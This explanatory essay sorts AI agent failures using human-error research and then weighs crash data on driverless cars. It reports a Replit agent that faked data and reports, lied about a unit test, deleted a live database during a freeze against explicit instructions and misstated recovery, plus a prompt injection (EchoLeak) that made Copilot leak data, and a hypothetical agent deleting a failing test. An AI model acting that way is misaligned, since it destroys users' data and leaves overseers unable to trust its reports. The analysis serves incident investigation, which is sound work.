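# Which classes of AI agent failure shrink with capability and which persist

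## Sorting agent failures with categories from human error research

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out tasks by acting on the world with little supervision. Most current agents combine a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more of it, with tools such as a web browser, a coding environment or an email account. The user describes a job in ordinary language, and the agent works step by step, using the result of each step to choose the next, until it treats the job as finished. People use agents to write software, buy things and compile research. A driverless car is also an agent, but a more specialised one.

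Agents fail for different reasons. An agent may overlook a line in an error message, rely on a price that changed last month, plan badly despite having everything it needs, or skilfully do something nobody asked for. These differences matter because models keep becoming more capable. Capability here means how well a model performs on tasks when it tries. More capable models fail less often overall, but some classes of failure may shrink more slowly than others, or not at all. Better reading should prevent an agent from missing the line in the error message, but it is less clear what would prevent it from skilfully pursuing the wrong goal.

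A common argument for automation, here called the replacement claim, is that because people cause most accidents, replacing them with machines will prevent most accidents. *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (Shappell and Wiegmann, 2000), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, gives a typical figure for aviation. It puts the proportion of civil and military accidents that involve human error at 70 to 80 percent. Whether machines would prevent those accidents depends on which of the pilots' errors they would also make and which new ones they would introduce. Comparing human and machine errors requires categories that fit both. The obvious place to look is the study of human error, where psychologists and engineers have been developing categories for decades.

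### How researchers sort human error

The psychologist James Reason sorted errors by the point at which an intention failed. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution* (2008), he asks whether the person intended to act, whether the actions went as planned, and whether they achieved what the person wanted. Actions that depart from the plan are slips, or lapses when memory fails. An error is a mistake when the actions follow the plan but miss the goal because the plan was inadequate.

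In Reason's medical examples, a physician who writes 5 milligrams when she means 0.5 has made a slip, and a nurse who gives a dose late has had a lapse. A physician who adjusts an antibiotic for a kidney patient with the wrong formula has made a mistake, and so has a junior doctor who makes no adjustment because he doesn't know that kidney patients need one. Slips can kill as easily as mistakes. In 1982 a driver in Wales took a double-decker bus along a route he normally drove in a single-decker, and a low railway bridge sheared off the top deck, killing six people. He had followed habit instead of his current intention, as people do in about 40 percent of the absent-minded slips Reason describes.

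The two doctors made different kinds of mistake. The distinction comes from Jens Rasmussen, a Danish control engineer whose classification Reason adopted, as the Flight Safety Foundation notes. In a 1983 paper, Rasmussen described three levels of performance. Skill-based behaviour runs without conscious control, like riding a bicycle. Rule-based behaviour applies a stored procedure to a situation the person recognises. Knowledge-based behaviour begins when no stored procedure fits, and the person has to reason towards an explicit goal using a mental model of how the system works.

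Moving up from rules to reasoning is hard. Rasmussen illustrated this with testimony from operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which suffered a partial meltdown in 1979. One operator told Congress that he had interpreted a high gauge level according to the emergency procedure, which the designers had based on the accidents they anticipated. Another recalled that the crew was still trying to work out which procedure to follow, but no procedure had been written for what was happening.

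(Rasmussen's term can mislead. A "knowledge-based" mistake is one that people make while reasoning in unfamiliar territory. They may lack a fact, but they may also have the facts and reason badly from them.)

Mica Endsley, an American human factors engineer, divided the stage before a decision into three levels in her 1995 model of situation awareness: perceiving the relevant elements, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. A pilot can misread the altimeter, read it correctly but not grasp that the aircraft is descending, or grasp that but fail to foresee the hill. All three errors can end in the same crash, but their remedies would differ.

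Shappell and Wiegmann's scheme, usually known as HFACS, applies such categories to accident records. They based it on more than 300 naval aviation accidents and on Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which an accident happens when holes in several layers of defence line up. Their top layer, unsafe acts, is divided into errors and violations. Errors are skill-based, perceptual, or decision errors. Decision errors are made by people who "did not have the appropriate knowledge or just simply chose poorly". A violation is a wilful disregard of the rules. It may be routine, like driving 64 in a 55 mph zone every day, or isolated, like flying under a bridge. The three layers behind unsafe acts are the condition of the crew, the quality of supervision, and the decisions of the organisation. In 1972, an airliner crashed in the Florida Everglades while the crew was busy with a burnt-out indicator light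 and nobody was watching the altitude. Shappell and Wiegmann classify this as poor coordination, which belongs to the layer for the condition of the crew.

### From pilots to agents

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan applied this approach to AI in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (August 2025). They wanted a method for investigating incidents, which they define as events in which the use of an agent leads to harm. Like the aviation researchers, they treat each incident as the end of a chain of causes.

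The chain starts with system factors, which stay the same wherever the agent works. These are its training data and the feedback it received, the learning method, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), and the scaffolding (the ordinary code that passes text between the model, the user and the tools). Contextual factors are specific to the job. The task may be vague, a tool may be broken or too powerful, or a web page may contain false information or hidden commands. A customer service agent that usually gives good advice may give generic advice on a busy day because the order-history service has stopped responding.

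The framework calls the errors closest to the harm cognitive errors and divides them into four groups, following the order in which an agent works: observation, understanding, decision-making and action execution. Ezell and colleagues illustrate them with a coding assistant that has to add Stripe payments to a website. The assistant may overlook a payment route that already exists in the code and plan a duplicate. It may misunderstand what a subscription is and so never write the code for recurring bills. It may decide to build its own card form when a safer ready-made one is available. It may carry out a sound plan carelessly and leave out the error handling. "Cognitive" here refers to observable flaws in an agent's behaviour, without implying anything about minds. The categories are meant for generating hypotheses.

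The main case, EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant, shows how hard the hypotheses are to test. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public information whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from its user's requests, or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. A model that reads more carefully would avoid the first failure but might still commit the second.

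### Four classes, a fifth label and a test

The four cognitive groups work well for an investigator who wants to repair one system, but the decision-making group is too broad for studying what happens as capability rises. It contains both "insufficient consideration of alternative courses of action" and the wrong selection or ranking of goals. Better planning should help an agent that has the right goal but a poor way of reaching it, but would only make an agent with the wrong goal more effective at pursuing it. If the two failures are counted together, a fall in one can hide a rise in the other. HFACS has a similar problem with a different distinction, since its decision errors include both those of people who lacked knowledge and those of people who had it and chose poorly.

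Pulling these apart gives four classes, with execution error kept as a fifth label for failures that happen after the deciding is over.

| Class | Definition | Nearest human category |
|---|---|---|
| Perception error | The agent fails to take in, or misreads, information that was available to it. | Perceptual errors in HFACS; Endsley's first level |
| Knowledge error | The agent acts on a false belief or lacks a fact it needed. | The junior doctor's mistake |
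| Judgement error | The agent has the information and the right aim but predicts, plans or decides badly. | Poor choices in HFACS; failures of Endsley's projection |
| Goal error | The agent competently pursues something other than what the people it works for intended. | Violations, without the element of will |
| Execution error | The plan was right but the action carried out was not the one planned. | Reason's slips and lapses |

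Goal errors don't correspond neatly to violations in human error research, because a violation requires an intent to break the rule, and nobody can determine intent from a log file. A goal error is therefore defined by what the behaviour was competently directed at. The definition doesn't assign blame either, since the cause may well be a person who wrote the task carelessly.

Other schemes, such as the five crash categories that traffic researchers use and several taxonomies built from agent logs, map imperfectly onto these classes. When a failure could fit more than one class, it helps to ask questions in a fixed order, much as in Reason's scheme, and assign the class that goes with the first yes.

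1. Did the agent do something other than what it had settled on doing? Then it made an execution error.
2. Did it miss or misread something in front of it, instructions included? Then it made a perception error.
3. Did it hold a false belief about the situation, or lack a fact about it that its plan depended on? Then it made a knowledge error.
4. Was it working towards something other than what the people it works for intended? Then it made a goal error.
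5. If none of these applies, the agent made a judgement error.

A yes counts only if correcting that one thing would have prevented the failure, because agents constantly overlook things and most of them make no difference. Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a program that fails a test, and the agent deletes the test. If it misread a file name and removed the wrong file, it made a perception error. If it read everything correctly, knew what the test was for, and deleted it to make the failure message go away, the answer is no to the first three questions and yes to the fourth.

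The order of the questions biases the count against goal errors. An analyst considers a goal error only after ruling out oversight and ignorance, and chooses the simpler explanation in doubtful cases. If the goal question came first, the count of goal errors would rise, because an agent that misses an instruction usually does something its user didn't intend. This is a reason for caution when comparing counts from studies that separated the categories differently.

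### A deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out Replit's agent for "vibe coding", which means describing software in plain language and letting the agent write the code. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) recounts his posts about it. On July 18 he complained that the agent kept covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports, and that it had lied about a unit test, a small automatic check on a piece of code. The agent then deleted his live database.

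The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). The agent deleted it during a "code and action freeze" that was supposed to stop any change to live systems. When questioned afterwards, the agent said it had run unauthorised commands, panicked when queries came back empty, and broken explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. It also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he did.

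So which class does the deletion belong to? Everything depends on evidence about the moment before the command ran.

An execution error would leave a mismatch in the logs between the action the agent chose and the action that ran. For example, the agent might have chosen a query that only reads data, and a faulty script might have turned it into a deletion. None of the press reports describes such a mismatch.

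This was a perception error only if the freeze instruction was in the text the model received and the agent's reasoning shows no trace of it. The instruction was probably in that text. SFist (2025) reports that in screenshots Lemkin posted, the agent admitted disregarding a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". But the agent wrote that after the fact, and a long session can exceed the amount of text a model takes in at once. If the scaffolding had dropped the instruction by the time of the deletion, the agent lacked a fact, and question 3 applies instead.

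Another fairly plausible knowledge error is that the agent mistook the live database for a disposable working copy. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent "in development" had deleted data from the production database, and he announced that the company would now separate development from production automatically. Logs could confirm the mistake if the agent's reasoning before the command referred to test data.

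Suppose instead that the agent mentioned both the freeze and the live data in its reasoning. If it then concluded that the empty queries signalled an emergency and that Lemkin would want the tables rebuilt, it made a judgement error, which HFACS lists for pilots as "misdiagnosed emergency". If its reasoning shows that it was trying to produce something that looked finished, regardless of the freeze, it made a goal error. The fake reports of the day before fit that reading. The events of July 20 also fit it to some extent. Lemkin tried again to freeze the code that day, and the agent broke the freeze within seconds of his first request, when it was unlikely to have forgotten the instruction. But Lemkin had concluded that products of this type offer no way to enforce a freeze, and without enforcement an agent could break one for any of these reasons.

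The agent's own explanation is weak evidence of why it deleted the database. Tom's Hardware quotes the question it was answering, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?", which already contains most of the answer. A language model can write a fluent confession whether or not the confession describes what caused the act. Ezell and colleagues caution that even the reasoning a model writes down before it acts does not always reflect the process behind the action. They would ask for the full activity logs (every prompt, tool result and command), the system's documentation, and a record of what each tool allowed the agent to do. Screenshots and posts can't replace those records, and the public evidence is not enough to classify the deletion with confidence.

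The false statement about recovery is a separate failure, so the questions need to be applied to it separately. The Stack pointed out that, according to Replit's documentation, a rollback also reverses database changes. Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the option. If it didn't know, this would be a knowledge error. It would be a goal error only if the logs showed that the agent had the correct information, had taken it in, and told him otherwise.

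### Rate, share and total harm

Each class of failure can be measured in three ways. Its failure rate is the number of failures per task attempted. Its failure share is its portion of all remaining failures. Its total harm is the number of tasks attempted times the failure rate times the average damage per failure. These measures can move in different directions at the same time, which is easiest to see with invented numbers.

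A weak agent might fail 500 of 1,000 tasks, with 20 of those failures due to goal errors. On the same tasks, a strong agent might fail only 85, including 10 through goal errors. Because the strong agent is so much better, people might then use it for ten times as many tasks.

| | Tasks | All failures | Goal errors | Goal-error rate | Goal-error share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak agent | 1,000 | 500 | 20 | 2% | 4% |
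| Strong agent | 1,000 | 85 | 10 | 1% | about 12% |
| Strong agent, wider use | 10,000 | 850 | 100 | 1% | about 12% |

The strong agent is safer with respect to goal errors, since its rate of them per task has halved. But goal errors now make up three times as large a share of failed runs, because the overall failure rate fell by a factor of almost six. The share of a class is its rate divided by the overall failure rate, so it rises whenever the class declines more slowly than failures in general. A rising share is therefore compatible with progress, and a study that collects only failures can't show whether a class is growing.

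The people affected experience the number of goal errors, which rose from 20 to 100. Total harm would stay level only if the average error did a fifth as much damage as before, and nothing guarantees that. Reason insists that circumstances determine how bad the outcome is far more than the type of error does. Switching on the kettle instead of the toaster is mildly embarrassing, but the same kind of slip at the controls of a nuclear power plant can be catastrophic. An agent's circumstances depend mostly on what it can access, and people tend to give more access to agents they trust more.

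### Dekker's objection

Sidney Dekker, a researcher on human factors and aviation safety, thinks this kind of sorting is flawed from the start. In *Punishing People or Learning from Failure?* he argues that an inquiry should begin with human error, but that investigators tend to stop once they reach that label. His model is the work of Paul Fitts and a colleague named Jones, who reviewed 460 cases of "pilot error" in 1947. *The New View of Human Error* recounts that in a large share of them, pilots had confused the flap handle with the landing gear handle. The two handles looked and felt alike and were next to each other. The label "pilot error" was accurate enough, but it didn't help explain the confusion until someone examined the cockpit.

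Dekker includes HFACS in his criticism. He considers entries such as "poor decision" or "failed to prioritize attention" to be judgements people make in hindsight, once they know which piece of information mattered. They don't explain why the action made sense to the person at the time. He calls counting them "entirely arbitrary and ultimately meaningless". He discusses at length ValuJet flight 592, which crashed after oxygen generators caught fire in its hold, killing 110 people. Maintenance workers had loaded the generators without safety caps, and prosecutors charged them. But the work card required them to tell "expired" canisters from "expended" ones, many of the workers had Spanish as their first language, and no caps were available in Miami.

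Shappell and Wiegmann also call it simplistic to put accidents down to pilot error, and three of their four layers cover causes behind the pilot's actions. Dekker replies that the extra layers only lead investigators to blame someone higher up.

The objection applies almost unchanged to agent logs. An analyst who knows that a database was lost will spot the one line about the freeze among thousands of others, and "perception error" will seem obvious. But the line may not have stood out in the text the model received, or the agent may never have received it. Ezell and colleagues mention a software agent that can't fix a bug because its scaffolding doesn't pass on all the error messages. A label assigned from such a log is best treated as a guess about where to look next.

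Investigators can rerun an agent's failure, which they can't do with an aircraft crash. With the same model version, scaffolding and inputs, they can run the incident again, then restore the missing error message or move the freeze notice to the top and see whether the failure goes away. Agents don't always repeat themselves, but with enough trials investigators can test whether a label is right. This answers much of Dekker's complaint about hindsight, at least where the developer grants access.

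His complaint about counting is harder to dismiss. If the same people label a weak and a strong model's failures by the same rules, some of the arbitrariness will cancel out, but not all of it. An analyst has more chances to find a wrong goal when a model writes out long, clear reasoning than when it writes a few words and acts, so a class of failure may appear to grow simply because it has become easier to see.

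Dekker also argues that technology relocates the potential for human error or changes its form. *The Field Guide to Human Error Investigations* (2002) lists new technology among the standard recommendations of the thinking he opposes, which assumes that people can't make errors in work that machines do. The Replit case fits his view. No person typed the command that deleted Lemkin's database, but people had built a product in which an agent working on a draft could reach the live data. The first fix Masad announced was to separate the draft from the live data.

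## The crash study that asked what replacing human drivers would prevent

People who argue for replacing human drivers usually cite the figure that human error causes 94 percent of crashes. If that were true, and driverless cars made none of those errors, only 6 of every 100 crashes would remain. In 2020, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, re-examined the crash files behind the figure to see what kinds of errors the drivers had made. They estimated that driverless cars might prevent only about a third of crashes if they drove too much like people, and developers objected the same day.

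### What the 94 percent counted

The number comes from *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated* (2015), a two-page statistical summary from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Between July 2005 and December 2007, NHTSA researchers monitored police and ambulance radio, went to crash scenes before they were cleared, and interviewed drivers and witnesses. They weighted the roughly 5,470 crashes in their sample to represent about 2.2 million nationwide. The sample included only crashes that brought out an ambulance, left at least one car needing a tow, and happened between 6 a.m. and midnight. The survey therefore missed the hours when drunk and sleepy drivers are most common, and probably understates how many crashes replacing human drivers would prevent.

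The researchers treated each crash as a chain of events. They identified the critical event that made the crash imminent, such as a car crossing the lane line, and normally recorded one "critical reason" for it. This was the immediate reason for the event and often the last failure in the chain. They assigned it to the driver in 94 percent of crashes, to the vehicle in 2 percent and to the road or weather in another 2 percent, and could not determine it in the rest. NHTSA warned in the same summary that the critical reason is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash".

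Two of the survey's cases show how much the results depend on which link in the causal chain counts as the last. NHTSA's *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008) describes a pickup driver who lost control while overtaking in heavy rain. Her rear tyres had 1/32 of an inch of tread left. The researchers coded the critical reason as a driver's decision error, driving too fast for conditions. Mueller's *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety* (2022) describes a Toyota that slid off a wet bend on rear tyres with no tread. The researchers coded the tyres as the critical reason and listed excessive speed as an associated factor. Both crashes combined worn tyres, rain and speed, but the pickup counts towards the 94 percent attributed to drivers and the Toyota towards the 2 percent attributed to vehicles. The researchers also inspected vehicles mainly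 from the outside, so they would have missed many hidden faults.

Similar figures circulated long before 2015. Smith (2013), in *Human error as a cause of vehicle crashes*, traced them to an Indiana University study of 1979 (90 to 93 percent), a British study of 1980 (95 percent) and an American one of 2001 (99 percent). The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the bar for blaming a driver can be very low. David Shinar, who worked on the Indiana study, complained that people cite it "for the wrong reason". Visual Expert quotes him as saying that the study identified behaviour that, had it been different, would have prevented the accident. Nearly all crashes would meet that test, since a driver could nearly always have gone slower or looked sooner. *Crash causes, countermeasures, and safety policy implications* (2019) attributes the 90 percent figure to this "threshold bias",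 and adds that a measure that prevents a crash need not match the crash's stated cause. For instance, a town can reduce speeding by narrowing a road, without replacing or retraining drivers.

Several NHTSA officials told Smith that they deliberately avoided the language of causation, but state agencies and the US Department of Transportation under Elaine Chao turned the finding into a claim that 94 percent of serious crashes happen "due to human error", often while promoting automated vehicles. In January 2022 Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, called that wording misleading and dangerous, as TTNews' *NTSB's Homendy Calls DOT's Serious Crash Stat Misleading* reports. NHTSA removed it from its website within days. In Streetsblog USA's *'It Ain't 94 Percent'* (2022), Homendy said that driverless-car companies had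 been using the figure to argue that their cars would "just fix it".

Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who works on driverless car safety, makes a more specific objection in Fraunhofer's *Autonomous Driving*. The 94 percent includes drivers who failed to avoid a crash that something else had started. An automated driver would face the same burst tyre or swerving truck, and the figure is not evidence that it would cope better.

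### Five categories of driver error

*What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?* (Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby, 2020) uses the same survey but records every driver-related factor that contributed to each crash, rather than relying on the single critical reason. It draws these factors from the case files and groups them into five categories, four of which correspond roughly to classes of agent failure.

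| IIHS category | Examples | Share of all crashes | Nearest class of agent failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing and perceiving | Distraction, blocked view, hazard noticed too late | 23% (this factor only) | Perception error |
| Incapacitation | Alcohol, drugs, illness, sleep | 10% | None |
| Planning and deciding | Speeding, illegal manoeuvres, following too closely | 41% | Judgement error, mixed with deliberate choices |
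| Execution and performance | Overcorrecting, poor evasive manoeuvres | 23% | Execution error, with some judgement error |
| Predicting | Misjudging a gap, or what another driver will do | 17% | Judgement error |

The researchers then imagined a future in which every vehicle drives itself. The vehicles would see better than people and could not be drunk or asleep, but would otherwise make the same errors. They would prevent the 23 percent of crashes that involved only perception factors and the 10 percent that involved an incapacitated driver, but the other 67 percent could still happen.

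The last three shares in the table add up to 81 percent, although only 67 percent of crashes remain, because one crash can have several factors. For example, a crash in which the driver takes a bend too fast and then turns the wheel too sharply counts under both planning and execution. Double counting accounts for at least 14 percentage points of the total. The true overlap is larger because the 67 percent also includes some crashes that involved no driver error, such as those caused by a broken axle.

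Overlap between factors also affects the 33 percent. A driver who was speeding while reading a text message had both a perception factor and a planning factor, so the crash is counted in the 67 percent even if looking up would have prevented it. NHTSA's count of critical reasons, which allows only one per crash, puts recognition errors such as inattention at about 39 percent of all crashes, well above 23 percent. The IIHS estimate may therefore be too low as a measure of what perfect perception would achieve. However, IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020), the institute's announcement of the study, acknowledges that preventing even this third would require sensors that always worked and systems that never malfunctioned.

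### Speeding as a preference

Speeding and illegal manoeuvres were by far the most common planning factors, contributing to 23 percent and 15 percent of crashes. Mueller and her co-authors say both reflect drivers' preferences. A habitual speeder has usually read the speed limit sign and correctly predicts that nothing will happen. The driver accepts a small risk to arrive sooner, which is a routine violation in Shappell and Wiegmann's scheme.

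Some of these drivers did make mistakes. A driver can misjudge a safe speed for a wet bend, and the woman in the pickup may not have known how little grip her tyres had. Better perception and prediction would help in such cases, but they wouldn't stop a driver from wanting to go faster.

The difference matters when a machine takes over the driving. If a car speeds because it misread a sign, that is a perception error, and better cameras should make it rarer. But a car set to drive fast by its owner makes no error of any class, not even a goal error, because it is doing what its owner intended, though the cyclist it passes had no say in the setting.

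### The replacement arithmetic

The figure of 67 percent depends on machines preventing every crash in the first group and none in the second, while causing no new ones. A small formula shows what happens when those assumptions change. Let today's crashes equal 1. Let *p* be the fraction of the perception and incapacitation crashes that machines prevent, *a* the fraction of all other crashes that they prevent, and *n* the number of new crashes they add, as a fraction of today's total. Then:

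**Residual crashes = 1 − 0.33*p* − 0.67*a* + *n***

Suppose machines prevent the whole first group and half of the second, and add 5 new crashes for every 100 that happen now. The residual is 1 − 0.33 − 0.335 + 0.05 = 0.385, or 38.5 percent of today's crashes. The first row below represents the IIHS scenario, and the last represents the popular reading of the 94 percent. Each row between them, other than the one for this example, changes one of the example's assumptions.

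| Scenario | *p* | *a* | *n* | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS scenario | 1 | 0 | 0 | 67% |
| Half of the other crashes prevented, a few added | 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 38.5% |
| Same, with imperfect perception | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 45.1% |
| Same, with better decisions and control | 1 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 18.4% |
| Same, with more new crashes | 1 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 53.5% |
| "Machines remove the 94 percent" | 1 | 0.91 | 0 | 6% |

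Raising *p* by ten percentage points lowers the residual by 3.3 points, while the same rise in *a* lowers it by 6.7. Each new crash per 100 adds one point. The popular reading is true only if machines prevent 91 percent of the crashes in the second group and cause no new ones. Machines that improved only on perception and sobriety would lose their advantage if they caused 33 new crashes for every 100 that happen today.

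Greater capability should raise *p* and the part of *a* that comes from prediction and vehicle control. The part that comes from speeding and illegal manoeuvres depends on what companies and riders ask for, so a much more capable machine may do no better on it.

The formula counts a scraped door and a death equally, and assumes the amount of driving stays the same. In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Zipper (2026) argues that self-driving cars will probably increase driving because riding in them is pleasant. Thirty percent more driving would raise a residual of 38.5 percent to 50 percent.

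Actual driverless cars have done better than the IIHS scenario. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) report in *Rise of the machines* that Waymo's driverless taxis had a crash rate 68 percent lower than human drivers in the same areas, though we can't tell from this overall figure which mix of *p*, *a* and *n* produced it.

### The developers' reply

Partners for Automated Vehicle Education (PAVE), a coalition of driverless-car companies and advocacy groups, rejected the assumption that machines would drive like people. According to Axios' *Between the lines on a recent self-driving car study*, the coalition compared this IIHS assumption to saying that a marble won't roll very far if it isn't round. PAVE (2020) argued that developers can program a car never to speed or break traffic laws, the two behaviours to which the study attributed 38 percent of crashes. The version IIHS first released had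 already removed 34 percent of crashes, so removing these as well brings the total to 72 percent. That corresponds to an *a* of about 0.58 in the formula, with no new crashes.

The 72 percent is probably somewhat high. Some drivers sped and made an illegal manoeuvre in the same crash, so adding the two shares counts those crashes twice. The figure also depends on the assumption that obeying the law would have prevented every one of these crashes, although some of the drivers made other errors too.

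Still, the reply is right about what is technically possible, and the IIHS researchers don't really dispute it. They conclude only that the errors will persist if designers program cars to behave like today's drivers. The two sides disagree about what companies will choose. In 2020 the coalition could say that no developer had hinted at letting riders trade safety for speed, as Automotive Fleet's *Industry Group Disputes IIHS Study on Life-Saving Potential of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports.

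That has since become harder to say. In October 2025 Tesla reintroduced a setting called "Mad Max" for its Full Self-Driving system. *How Tesla's 'Mad Max mode' raises concerns for self-driving car safety* (Zipper, 2025) describes a driver's video of a car in this mode passing a 65 mph sign at 82 mph. Full Self-Driving, despite its name, is a driver-assistance feature that needs constant human supervision. NHTSA asked Tesla about the mode and said that the human behind the wheel is "fully responsible" for obeying traffic laws (Carrier Management, 2025). The coalition could fairly answer that its promise was about cars without drivers.

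But Waymo's taxis have no driver, and a senior manager confirmed that the company had made them "confidently assertive". Zipper reports that the taxis received 589 tickets for illegal parking in San Francisco in 2024. Waymo says appropriate assertiveness is crucial for safety and traffic flow, and it has a point, because a car that would never cross a double yellow line could not get round a van unloading in its lane. Parking in a bike lane because a passenger wants to get out there is harder to defend on safety grounds.

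A log of speeds alone would not show whether a car was following a preference or making a mistake. In September 2026 a Belgian road-safety group reported that Tesla's supervised system had exceeded the limit in most of the 30 km/h zones the group tested around Brussels (Sinkewicz, *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits, attempted prohibited cyclist passes*, 2026). The group found that the system often misread the limits, which would make at least some of the speeding a perception error (Claims Journal, *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds*, 2026). In October NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (NHTSA, 2026) lists the allegation as not yet evaluated. If the allegation is correct, investigators would need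 to know whether the cars missed the signs, didn't know the zones were active, or had instructions that allowed the speed.

### What automation adds

Human factors researchers have a more general objection, which concerns *n*. The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set it out in a 1983 paper about industrial plants and aircraft, *Ironies of Automation*. She argued that designers automate because they consider the operator unreliable, but designers also make errors, which cause new problems. They also leave the operator whatever tasks they could not work out how to automate, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. People are bad at monitoring a machine when very little happens, and operators who rarely control a process by hand lose the skill to do it. An operator who is out of practice therefore has to take over when the job is hardest. Bainbridge concluded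 that the most reliable systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may require the most investment in operator training.

Later researchers used the term "substitution myth" for the idea that a machine can take over one part of a job without changing the rest. Dekker and David Woods argued in 2002 that dividing tasks according to what people and machines each do best fails because automation changes how people work and requires them to develop new skills and routines. In the formula, the myth amounts to raising *p* while assuming *n* stays at zero.

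Partly automated cars fit Bainbridge's description closely. In 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-E cars using BlueCruise, a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, hit stopped vehicles in Texas and Pennsylvania, killing three people. The NTSB found that overreliance on the automation contributed to both crashes. At the hearing, Homendy said drivers using such systems are much more likely than others to look at phones or dashboard screens (Spotlight PA, 2026). By taking over the steering, the system made it easier for drivers to stop watching the road, an effect that a count of errors from ordinary cars could not have included.

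The objection is weaker for cars with no one at the wheel, because nobody there can become complacent. But it still applies in part, because Waymo and its competitors employ remote staff to help when a car gets stuck. Those workers face a version of Bainbridge's problem, since they have to deal with unusual situations from a distance and at short notice. Smith pointed out in 2013 that automation also shifts some error from driver to designer. A designer's mistake can affect more cars than a driver's bad habit, because it can reach every car that receives the same software update.

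Another source of new crashes is machines failing where most people would have coped. These crashes belong in *n*, but a survey of past crashes cannot measure them. NHTSA's researchers investigated only crashes, so their files leave out drivers who felt their worn tyres slip in the rain and slowed down in time, or who saw floodwater across the road and turned back. Zipper notes that self-driving cars have driven into floodwater.

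## What driverless cars have got right and wrong on the road

Driverless cars have now covered enough miles to test the IIHS estimate that they might prevent only about a third of crashes. Most of the evidence is about Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, because other operators publish little or nothing about how far their cars drive without a person at the wheel.

### The prediction and the record

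Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) estimated that Waymo's crash rate was 68 percent below that of human drivers. They started with 736 crashes that operators had reported to NHTSA between 2021 and 2024. Operators had to report even the lightest contact, while people often don't report crashes at all, so the researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash. They answered yes or maybe for 159 of them. Waymo cars with no driver accounted for 64 of those, in about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas.

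The reduction is about twice what the 2020 scenario allowed. Even if the cars had perfect perception and caused no new crashes, they must also have prevented about half of the crashes that remained in the scenario. The comparison is rough because the 2020 estimate came from more serious crashes on all kinds of road, whereas the new count includes milder ones and leaves out freeways. Also, unlike the cars in the scenario, Waymo's cars share the road with people who run into them, and the new count includes those crashes.

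The most recent comparison is Waymo's own, which covers 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. It uses the method from a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The human benchmark is police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same counties, again excluding freeways. Waymo raises the human injury figures to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that people don't report, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It can't adjust for the time of day, because nobody has mileage figures by time of day.

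The table shows how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance, leaving out some rare types.

| Crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% |
| – between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| – single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| – with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
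| – with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| – with a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| – sideswipes and similar | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| – front to rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |

How much safer Waymo's cars appear depends on the benchmark for human drivers. For San Francisco, Waymo assumes that people have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS assume 1.27. Some of the gap comes from Waymo's correction for unreported crashes, and some from geography, since the IIHS figure covers Oakland and other surrounding areas as well as the dense city where the cars mostly drove. Waymo's cars have 90 percent fewer injury crashes than people on Waymo's benchmark and 76 percent fewer on the IIHS benchmark.

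Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to make a statistical claim about deaths, and the IIHS data support that. Human drivers in the study were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would average about one fatal crash in 50 million miles and would have none about a third of the time, so Waymo's record of no fatal crashes over that distance means little. Over 271 million miles the expected number is about six, which is still so small that one or two crashes could change the conclusion. Waymo also simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver.

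### Which crashes fell most

The largest reductions are in crashes that people cause by driving too fast, falling asleep, or turning across traffic when there isn't time. A driverless car can't fall asleep and obeys the speed limit, so it should rarely leave the road on its own. Intersections are harder because the software has to predict what other drivers will do, so the 96 percent reduction in crashes there is good evidence that the improvement goes beyond perception.

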